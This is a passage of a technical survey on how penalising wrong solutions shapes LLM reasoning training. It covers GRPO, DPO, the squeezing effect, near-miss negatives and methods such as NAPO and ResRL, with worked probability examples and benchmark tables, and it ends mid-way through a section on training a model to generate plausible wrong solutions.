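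Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, replaced some or all of the student's solutions with solutions from a weaker model of the same family. They call these sampled solutions "negative" rollouts because of their source, without checking whether they are right or wrong. The teacher still scores each token, so a good token from the weaker model can earn a positive reward, but the average reward is negative as long as the weaker model's predictions are closer to the student's than to the teacher's. The student therefore trains more on tokens that a weaker model would choose and the teacher would not.

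The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 students. In thinking mode, the model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers.

| Student | Untrained (%) | Ordinary on-policy distillation (%) | With the weaker model's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, thinking off | 35.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| 4B, thinking off | 46.8 | 62.2 | 70.5 |
| 1.7B, thinking on | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
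| 4B, thinking on | 72.9 | 70.7 | 72.2 |

With thinking off, the weaker model's solutions added about eight points. They also raised the averages for code and science by up to 10.9 points. With thinking on, the gains were much smaller, and the larger student ended slightly below its untrained score. Using only the weaker model's solutions would have raised that student's mathematics score to 74.1% but lowered its code score from 52.9% to 49.6%. The group chose the share of weaker solutions for each setting after seeing the benchmark results, which favours their method somewhat.

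Both methods used the same 30,000 questions and 100 training steps, so extra data or computation can't explain these gains. Using only the weaker model's solutions, which can be prepared in advance, reduced the smaller student's training time in thinking mode from 9 hours 19 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, not counting the time to generate them.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether any change in the source of the solutions would help. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter student on solutions from the 0.6-billion model beat ordinary on-policy distillation, but solutions from the larger models, including the teacher, lowered accuracy. Making the student itself write worse solutions helped much less. On a set of four benchmarks, the weaker model's solutions added 3.4 points, while asking the student to answer like an elementary school pupil added 1.0 and sampling more randomly added 0.9. Removing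 three of the student's layers while it wrote the solutions lowered the score by 0.8.

These controls are good evidence that a weaker model's solutions are useful for training when a strong teacher scores them. They don't show that the wrong solutions caused the benefit, because the weaker model also solves some problems correctly. Training one student on the weaker model's correct solutions and another on its wrong ones, with equal numbers of tokens, would separate their effects.

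## How a penalty moves probability between answers

Penalising a wrong solution during training makes other texts more likely, but the loss does not specify which ones. The freed probability may go to the right answer or to another mistake, depending on the probabilities the model already assigns.

### The update for a single token

At each position the model computes a number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

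$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising one logit makes that token more likely and all the others less likely.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analysed a simple penalty. For a token $y$ from a wrong solution, the loss is the token's own probability, $\pi_y$. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction that lowers this loss, and differentiating the softmax gives the change:

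$$\Delta z_v=\begin{cases}-\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v=y,\\ +\eta\,\pi_y\,\pi_v & \text{if } v\neq y,\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The penalised token's logit falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, and together the rises equal the fall.

Suppose a solver is about to write its answer to the pens problem, and treat each price as a single token. It gives £12 a probability of 0.6, the right answer of £8 a probability of 0.3, and £6 a probability of 0.1. It samples £12, and the answer check rejects it. With $\eta=1$, the update is:

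| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 (wrong, penalised) | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.50 |
| £8 (right) | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| £6 (wrong) | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.11 |

The loss contains no information about which answer is right. The right answer receives most of the probability freed by the penalty only because it was already the model's second choice.

Now suppose the model's second choice is also wrong:

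| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 (wrong, penalised) | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.49 |
| £8 (right) | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| £6 (wrong) | 0.35 | +0.21 | 0.45 |

About 96% of the freed probability goes to £6. If the solver samples £6 next and training penalises that answer, most of the probability goes back to £12. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.34, close to their starting values.

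Real training steps are much smaller, and they change the model's weights, which affect many positions at once. But the examples show that a penalty works well when the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability, and does little when the model makes several wrong answers much more likely.

### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues split reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards into two parts. *Positive sample reinforcement* makes right solutions more likely, and *negative sample reinforcement* makes wrong solutions less likely. For a given problem, the losses are

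$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}=-P_{\text{right}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}=P_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ are the total probabilities of all right and all wrong solutions. These add up to 1, so the two losses differ only by a constant. If training could average over every solution the model might write, both would give the same update. Any difference in results has to come from how training works in practice, and above all from the small number of solutions it samples.

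The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight solutions per problem. One run used only the right solutions and another only the wrong ones. They compared these runs with GRPO and PPO, which use both, and sampled 256 solutions to each test problem to measure Pass@k.

| Training | MATH Pass@1 (%) | MATH Pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025 Pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025 Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
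| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, and did not reduce Pass@256. Training on right solutions alone also raised Pass@1, but the resulting solver did worse on MATH than the untrained model when given four or more attempts per problem. The AIME differences are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, and the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem.

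The token update explains why reinforcement can reduce variety. For a right solution, every sign in the formula reverses, so the sampled token's logit rises and each other logit falls by an amount proportional to its token's probability. Suppose the solver uses one right method with probability 0.6, another right method with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. Reinforcing the first method changes these probabilities to about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.085. More than four fifths of the first method's gain comes from the other right method.

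Penalties spread the probability they remove over several alternatives instead. They also stop once the solver no longer writes wrong solutions to a problem, while reinforcement continues. They barely affect tokens the model is almost sure of, such as ordinary grammar, because the change in a token's logit is scaled by $1-\pi_y$. At a probability of 0.99, the logit falls by only 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues tracked *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed close to the untrained model's level when training only penalized wrong solutions, and dropped quickly when training only rewarded right ones. GRPO and PPO fell in between.

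*Weighted-REINFORCE* follows from these results. It trains on both correct and incorrect solutions but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 and kept Pass@256 close to the untrained model's. The main comparison doesn't include the same method with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of this comes from the reweighting.

#### An independent comparison

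Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on two models that had learned to write long reasoning traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They computed GRPO advantages for each full group, then discarded either the right or the wrong solutions before the update. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, which resembles the training problems, and average accuracy on four tests that differ more from them.

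| Training | AIME 2024, 1.5B (%) | Other tests, 1.5B (%) | AIME 2024, 7B (%) | Other tests, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Both kinds | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |
| Wrong solutions only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Right solutions only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |

Training with penalties alone again came close to full training, and for the smaller model it did slightly better on the less familiar tests. It also made that model more robust to irrelevant text in the prompt. In a longer, three-stage run, the best average was 49.6%, from using only wrong solutions in the first two stages and both correct and wrong solutions in the third. Using both throughout gave 47.5%.

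Training on right solutions alone can work almost as well as also penalizing wrong ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and raised its average on five mathematics tests from 19.1% to 41.1%. Removing all the penalties lowered the result by only 1.3 points.

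All three groups used Qwen models or models built on them, which are strong at mathematics even before this training. Before it, the model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. This resembles the first worked example, where the right answer was already a likely alternative. The results may not carry over to a solver that rarely finds right answers.

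### When the penalised text is already unlikely

DPO and REDI penalise the logarithm of a text's probability instead of the probability itself. For a single token the loss is $\log\pi_y$, and its gradient is the gradient of $\pi_y$ divided by $\pi_y$. The logits therefore change by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\quad(v\neq y).$$

The step has the same direction as before but is $1/\pi_y$ times as large. That is about 1.7 times as large for a token with probability 0.6, and 100 times for one with probability 0.01.

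Suppose the solver gives £12 a probability of 0.60, £8 a probability of 0.39, and an irrelevant remark about fountain pens, like solution D, the remaining 0.01. Training penalises that remark with $\eta=1$.

| Text | Before | After, probability loss | After, log-probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 (wrong) | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| £8 (right) | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.344 |
| Irrelevant remark (penalised) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

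With the log-probability loss, the right answer loses far more probability than the irrelevant remark started with. All the lost probability goes to £12, the model's most likely mistake. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

A short rule shows when it happens. For a small step with either loss, a token $v$ other than the penalised one becomes more likely only if

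$$\pi_v+\pi_y>\sum_u\pi_u^2.$$

The right-hand side can never exceed the largest probability, so if training penalises the model's top choice, every alternative gains. If it penalises a very unlikely token, only tokens that already have a high probability gain, and the rest lose. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.51. The left-hand side is 0.61 for £12, which therefore gains probability, and 0.40 for £8, which loses it.

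Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single softmax output, penalising an option makes it less likely and makes the most likely of the other options more likely. They describe two further results as trends: less likely options tend to lose probability, and the effect is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few options or when the penalised option is very unlikely.

These trends fit what the two researchers saw when they trained language models with DPO on stored responses. Every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones and close variants of them. The decline was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, which sharpens the model's probabilities. The researchers argue that the lost probability went to whatever was already most likely, which could explain why such models sometimes repeat the same phrases. Squeezing is one possible cause of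 likelihood displacement.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so the later penalties no longer fall on very unlikely text.

DPO has its own partial safeguard, since it gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, reports that this is often not enough. It finds that rejected responses the model can already easily tell from preferred ones still produce large, noisy updates.

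#### Sampled and stored mistakes

GRPO is less exposed to squeezing because it trains on solutions the solver writes itself. GRPO's update for each sampled token has the log-probability form, with a factor of $1-\pi_y$ and no factor of $\pi_y$, so a token with probability 0.01 receives almost the full penalty when it appears. But it appears only about once in a hundred samples, so the average update is the same as for the probability loss. Zhu and colleagues' formula describes this average better than it describes GRPO's response to any one sample. DPO applies its penalty every time training uses a stored pair, however unlikely the rejected text is.

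Sampling does not remove the problem entirely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines GRPO for agents that use search tools and identifies unlikely wrong responses as one of two main sources of harm to right ones. The other is close similarity between wrong and right responses.

In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) teach a model to look at images more carefully. They hide the important parts of an image, collect a wrong answer, and penalise that answer as a response to the full image. An answer written for the altered image may be very unlikely for the original, so they discard candidates that are much less likely than the model's usual responses. They also cap the penalty at the size of the smallest advantage in the ordinary group.

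### How GRPO sets the size of a penalty

GRPO does not penalise every wrong solution equally. Deng and colleagues work out its advantages when a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a share $p$ of the group is right, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\hat A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

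For a group of eight solutions, this gives:

| Right solutions in the group | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A mistake on a problem the solver nearly always gets right receives seven times the penalty of a mistake on a problem it nearly always gets wrong. In every row, the positive and negative advantages add to zero, so the right solutions together carry as much weight as the wrong ones together. Each solution of the rarer kind therefore counts for more, whether it is a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one.

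This may help on hard problems, where the second worked example suggests that penalties do little good. With fixed rewards of 1 and −1, seven wrong solutions would outweigh a single right one, but in GRPO they only balance it.

### Groups with no right solution

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong or all right, because they all score the same as the group average. Mu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem in two popular training sets, and got both right and wrong solutions for only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other.

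Researchers tried replacing a wrong solution with a correct one from another source. This restores the contrast within the group, but learning from problems beyond the solver's ability remained difficult.

Another option is to give every wrong solution a fixed negative reward, regardless of the rest of the group. Weighted-REINFORCE does this, but it can work badly on hard problems. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, tested it on a training set where Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially succeeded in less than 20% of attempts. Because the problems were so hard, they gave right solutions half the weight of wrong ones, instead of a tenth. They also tested their own method, NAPO.

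| Training | AIME 2024 Pass@1 (%) | AIME 2024 Pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025 Pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025 Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 73.3 | 3.1 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 28.3 | 70.0 | 13.5 | 46.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 15.2 | 56.7 | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| NAPO | 29.9 | 80.0 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

On AIME 2024, Weighted-REINFORCE reached about half of GRPO's Pass@1 and solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the untrained model. The same base model did well with this method on MATH, so the difficulty of the training problems is a likely explanation. When right answers are rare, penalising one mistake mostly makes other mistakes more likely.

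NAPO uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group of solutions includes a correct one. If all are wrong, it ranks them and penalises some more than others. The ranking is based on a study in which researchers repeatedly trained a solver on the same 1,024 problems and recorded when it first solved each one. Its wrong attempts at problems it later solved tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning than its attempts at problems it never solved.

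To measure this, NAPO computes the *effective branching* at each token, which is roughly the number of next tokens the model is seriously considering. It divides the average over the first fifth of the solution by the average over the whole solution. The resulting score, $d_i$, sets the advantage:

$$\hat A_i=-\frac{d_i-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}.$$

Suppose four wrong solutions have scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which give them advantages of 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −1. The solution with the most uncertain opening gets the largest penalty, because the model had plausible alternatives there and a small change might lead it to one. When the model is sure of a bad opening, it has no useful alternative to move the probability to.

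NAPO's Pass@256 was 10 points (three problems) higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and nearly 7 points (two problems) higher on AIME 2025. Pass@1 hardly changed. On Math-Beyond, a set of problems chosen to be hard for the untrained model, NAPO solved 35.9% within 256 attempts and GRPO solved 33.7%, both less than the untrained model's 39.8%.

Equal penalties did much worse than NAPO's graded ones. When every solution in an all-wrong group had an advantage of −0.1, Pass@256 on AIME 2024 was 17.5 points lower than with NAPO, and with −1 it was 30 points lower. NAPO's average penalty probably lies between these two values, so the difference in penalty strength may account for part of the gap. A run that assigned NAPO's penalties to the wrong solutions at random would test whether the ranking matters.

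### When a penalty falls on a sound step

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a solution, so a wrong solution's sound steps receive the same penalty as its mistake. Suppose seven of eight solutions to the pens problem are right. Three of them open by forming four groups of three, as does the only wrong one, solution C. The other four right solutions start from the price of a single pen. At the shared opening, the advantages add up to

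$$3\times 0.38-2.65\approx-1.51,$$

so the update makes a sound step less likely. There is some logic to this, because that opening led to the right answer less often than the alternative. But the fault was in C's multiplication, and a better update would have targeted only that. If all seven right solutions had used the same opening, the total would have been zero. In training with penalties alone, nothing offsets the −2.65.

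Deng and colleagues measured how penalties affect the probability of right solutions. For each question, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update, and recorded how much more likely the right solutions became. The gain was often very small, and in some cases the right solutions became less likely. Removing the penalties usually made the gain much larger, although for one model it sometimes reduced the gain.

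The smallest gains came from questions whose wrong solutions were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. For example, one wrong solution to the question of how many odd primes are less than 30 listed all the primes correctly, but dropped 29 at the last step and answered 8 instead of 9. The most damaging penalties fell on tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were part of the solution's sound reasoning.

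The group's method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on such tokens. Its average accuracy was higher than GRPO's in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The smaller gains are uncertain because each model gave only one answer per question. Solving one extra AIME problem accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain.

#### ResRL

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, argue that emphasising penalties makes this problem worse. Their analysis looks at the model's output layer, which turns an internal vector $x$ into logits. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the overlap between the updates from two token positions is

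$$\langle g_1,g_2\rangle=\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle\,\langle x_1,x_2\rangle.$$

A penalty at one position can therefore undo reinforcement at another when the two positions have similar internal vectors and similar prediction errors. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem contain many such pairs of positions.

ResRL takes the internal vectors from a problem's right solutions and finds the main directions in which they vary. For each token in a wrong solution, it measures how much of the token's vector lies outside those directions. A small remainder suggests that the token belongs to reasoning shared with right solutions, so ResRL reduces the penalty on that token and keeps the full penalty for tokens with a large remainder.

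The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 35.9 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| ResRL | 48.6 | 57.0 | 64.7 |

The paper highlights a 9.4% relative improvement over Weighted-REINFORCE, which is 4.9 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The other two models gained 1.1 and 2.8 points. ResRL also changes the reward to discourage long answers, so these gains don't isolate the effect of protecting shared steps. Deng and colleagues' single-update experiment is more direct evidence that penalties can hold back the probability of correct solutions.

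Penalties alone can still succeed because the factor $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero for shared steps that the solver already writes almost every time, so a penalty barely changes their probability. The harm falls mainly on sound steps that the solver does not yet write reliably, and these may be the ones it most needs to learn.

### Whether penalties steer training

According to Zhu and colleagues, penalties move the solver towards better alternatives that it was already fairly likely to give. The token formula supports this for a single update, but over thousands of updates the solver's probabilities change, and penalties interact with the reinforcement of right solutions.

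Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested the explanation over whole training runs with a method they call *endpoint probing*. They take the fully trained model's responses to a set of held-out prompts as the endpoint. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and ask whether the penalties at that stage were moving the model towards those responses or away from them. The score is

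$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the loss for imitating the endpoint responses and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the training loss under study. A positive score means that a small step on $\mathcal{L}$ would make the endpoint responses more likely. Because gradients add, the method can score penalties and reinforcement separately. In checks with DPO and PPO, the scores closely matched the actual effect of a single step.

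The role of penalties depended on the training method:

- When the group used only penalties, to make a model forget certain facts, the scores were positive throughout. Penalties alone can steer a model in a consistent direction, as Zhu and colleagues' explanation suggests.
- In DPO, penalties had no clear steering effect on prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from another dataset, they pushed away from the endpoint early in training and towards it later, while reinforcement did the reverse.
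- In PPO and GRPO, reinforcement consistently pushed towards the endpoint and penalties pushed away from it. The two nearly cancelled.

Penalties can help even when their scores are negative. When the researchers removed DPO's penalties during the early stage of training, where the scores were negative, the final model's responses won fewer comparisons. They suggest that penalties act as a brake early in DPO training, and that in PPO and GRPO they keep the model exploring alternatives. The suggestion about exploration fits the higher entropy that Zhu and colleagues found with penalties alone. But endpoint probing compares the model with its own later responses, which may be wrong, so it cannot show whether the alternatives are better.

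*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in GRPO, the gradient from wrong solutions matches the direction of the overall update much better than the gradient from right solutions does. This need not contradict the study above, because the two measure different things. Penalties could dominate the direction of individual updates but largely cancel out over a run, while a weaker but steadier push from right solutions determines where the model ends up. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

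Wang and colleagues also adjusted the strength of penalties during training. For DPO, they gradually moved the emphasis from reinforcement to penalties. For GRPO, one version strengthened the penalties as the solver got more groups of answers entirely right, which is when it risks settling on a single way of solving each problem. The adjusted methods beat the standard ones on every task, averaged over three runs. But the schedules differed between tasks, and they chose the settings using validation data. The results support varying the strength of penalties but don't establish one schedule that works for every task.

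## Which wrong solutions teach most

Solutions C and D of the pens problem are both wrong, but a model learns different things from them. C matches A until it makes a multiplication error, so a model that ranks A above C has to judge that step correctly. D is a remark about fountain pens, so a model can rank A above D just by detecting that D contains no arithmetic. A competent solver would also almost never write D.

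DPO also tends to give near misses more weight as training goes on. The size of each update is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l)-\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big),$$

in the same notation as the DPO loss. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the model separates the two texts, which should happen faster for A and D than for A and C. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 30 between the log-ratios leaves a weight of 0.05, while a gap of 5 leaves 0.38. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that pairs of very different solutions let a model rely on surface features, while close pairs force it to refine particular steps.

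But penalising a near miss can also make correct solutions less likely, because they share many of its steps. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Learning from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of wrong answers separately from that of right ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to imitate right answers and another copy to imitate wrong answers. To answer a test question $q$, they scored each option $a$ by the difference

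$$s(a)=\log p^{+}(a\mid q)-\log p^{-}(a\mid q),$$

where $p^{+}$ comes from the copy trained on right answers and $p^{-}$ from the copy trained on wrong ones. They chose the option with the highest score.

One training question asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (right) and salt water (wrong). Suppose the first copy gives log-probabilities of −5.0 to table salt and −4.5 to salt water, so it would choose salt water on its own. If the second copy gives −6.0 and −3.5, subtracting these from the first copy's values gives scores of +1.0 and −1.0, so the pair chooses table salt.

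On ARC-Challenge, the multiple-choice science test, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training and 66% after imitating the right answers to 6,615 questions. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised its score to 81%. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 52% to 55%, then to 73%. Most of the gain came from a few hundred examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points for Mistral with only eight more updates. Doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point.

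Training on right answers was hardly necessary, since accuracy followed a similar curve when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the model before fine-tuning. They argue that so few wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Training on right answers had made the right options more likely but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made those wrong options much more likely and the right ones less likely, even though that copy never saw a right answer in fine-tuning.

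#### Plausible, irrelevant and unrelated answers

Hamdan and Yuret then compared three sources of wrong answers for the same questions:

- *Plausible:* another option from the same question, such as "salt water".
- *Irrelevant:* a wrong answer to a different ARC question, such as "reduce the energy requirements".
- *Unrelated:* text from a different test, such as "is playing the piano".

More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, but even unrelated text raised it to 70%, four points above training on right answers alone. Unrelated text may help because a model trained on mismatched answers learns to score how likely each answer's wording is regardless of the question. Subtracting that score would remove the advantage of options that merely use common phrases.

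This method can only choose among given options. Hamdan and Yuret note that generating text from two models combined in this way is hard, so the experiment does not show that a solver would write better solutions.

#### Whether the wrong options give themselves away

The second copy may also have learned to spot wrong options by how test writers phrase them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a short everyday text continues, and 39% on MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. Guessing would score 25% on either.

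Hamdan and Yuret's method reached 96% on HellaSwag with Mistral, but given this result, that score is weak evidence of learning from mistakes. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) points to a likely source of the cues: people wrote HellaSwag's right answers, and a model wrote the wrong ones.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not always relying on phrasing, however. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the four options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink container, or because it infers that the question is about recycling.

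For ARC, Hamdan and Yuret's comparison is evidence that phrasing is not the whole explanation. Their irrelevant answers were also wrong options from ARC, so they had the same style as the plausible ones but helped less. The unrelated text had none of ARC's style and still helped. Phrasing could account for part of the jump to 81%. Training the second copy on ARC's wrong options without the questions would show how much.

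### Near misses in a solver's training

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, ran a more direct test with a model that writes full solutions. Their loss gives the log-probability ratio of each solution a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big[\log\rho(y)-\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}-\log Z(x)\Big)\Big]^2.$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the checker can read, and 0 for an answer it cannot read. Here $\beta$ is 0.2, and $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is estimated from 24 solutions by the original model. If half of these get a reward of 1 and half get 0, $\log Z$ is about 4.31. The target change in log probability is then +0.69 for a right solution, which makes it twice as likely as before, and −4.31 for a wrong one with zero reward, which makes it about 75 times less likely. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss stops pushing a wrong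 solution's probability down once it reaches its target.

The group trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 problems, each with two correct traces from a stronger model and, in some runs, a wrong one. They sorted the wrong traces by hand into near misses, which had largely valid reasoning and one local error, and clearly invalid traces, which had unsupported or incoherent reasoning. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

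| Wrong traces added per problem | Accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| One, clearly invalid | 42.6 | 62.7 |
| One, unsorted | 44.6 | 68.7 |
| Two, unsorted | 44.1 | 67.0 |
| One, near miss | 45.2 | 70.6 |

On all four benchmarks, near misses improved both measures and clearly invalid traces lowered them. About 35% of the unsorted traces were near misses, which fits their intermediate result. Adding a second unsorted trace made the results worse, so more wrong solutions are not always better.

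Each row of results comes from a single training run. When the group repeated the standard version five times, accuracy varied by only a few hundredths of a point and Pass@32 by about 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps. Every run also trained on hundreds of thousands of the solver's own solutions, both right and wrong, and the one wrong trace added per problem made up only about 2% of the total. An eight-point difference in Pass@32 is surprisingly large for such a small change in the data, so the result needs replication elsewhere.

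Cheng and colleagues did not establish why the invalid traces did harm. One possible explanation is the squeezing effect, because the solver is probably very unlikely to generate an incoherent trace, and penalising unlikely text can make right answers less likely.

#### Selecting near misses for DPO

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) tested near misses with DPO in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The wrong solution correctly calculates that he owes $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gets $8.00 instead of $9.20.

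To find such cases, they built a program that compares a solution with a reference on six measures, including missing steps, contradictions and the final answer. A weighted sum of these measures gives a "wrongness" score between 0 and 1. The notebooks solution scores 0.37, mostly because of the wrong answer and the contradiction in the last step. The group kept rejected solutions that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and had a clear fault in logic or structure, which reduced about 600,000 traces to some 10,000 pairs.

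They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models on these selected pairs and, for comparison, on random pairs of right and wrong solutions. Random pairs lowered accuracy on the competition problems in MATH by 0.8 to 1.1 points, while selected pairs raised it by 1.5 to 1.9. On grade-school problems, random pairs added 0.6 to 0.8 points and selected pairs 2.3 to 3.8.

Near misses may not be the only reason the selected pairs did better. The selected pairs also had individual weights, so some counted up to four times as much as others. The program also favoured coherent preferred solutions, while the random pairs could include a preferred solution like B. Lu and colleagues suggest that such flawed "correct" solutions help explain why random pairs did harm.

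#### Evidence that rejected texts matter little

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the preferred and rejected texts separately. Better preferred texts consistently improved DPO's results. Changing the quality of the rejected texts while keeping the preferred ones fixed barely changed the results.

They also derived the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when the two texts in a pair are independent:

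$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected texts. Suppose two sets of rejected texts differ only in kinds of text that are rarely preferred. The ratio is close to zero for those texts either way, so both sets lead to similar models. Replacing one irrelevant remark with another should therefore change little.

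The formula describes a model that can set every probability independently and has been trained to the optimum. A real solver trains on a limited number of pairs, and each update also affects similar texts, so near misses could still help. Pan and colleagues tested a range of tasks in which quality is a matter of degree. Their finding may apply less to mathematics, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Even so, it makes Lu and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret, because the preferred texts in that comparison changed too.

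### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Near misses can be scarce among a solver's own samples. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a separate model to produce them. They call its output *Plausible Negative Samples* (PNS).

They first trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using this reward:

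$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}+0.5\,r_{\text{quality}} & \text{if the format is valid and the answer is wrong,}\\ 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}} & \text{if the format is valid and the answer is right,}\\ -1 & \text{if the format is invalid.}\end{cases}$$

- $r_{\text{judge}}$ is the trained judge's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is high when the judge mistakes a wrong solution for a good one. The group rounds it to coarse levels so that the model gains nothing from tiny increases.
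- $r_{\text{quality}}$ comes from a second, prompted judge. It marks the solution from 0 to 3 on relevance, consistency, following instructions and clear writing, and the total is divided by 12.
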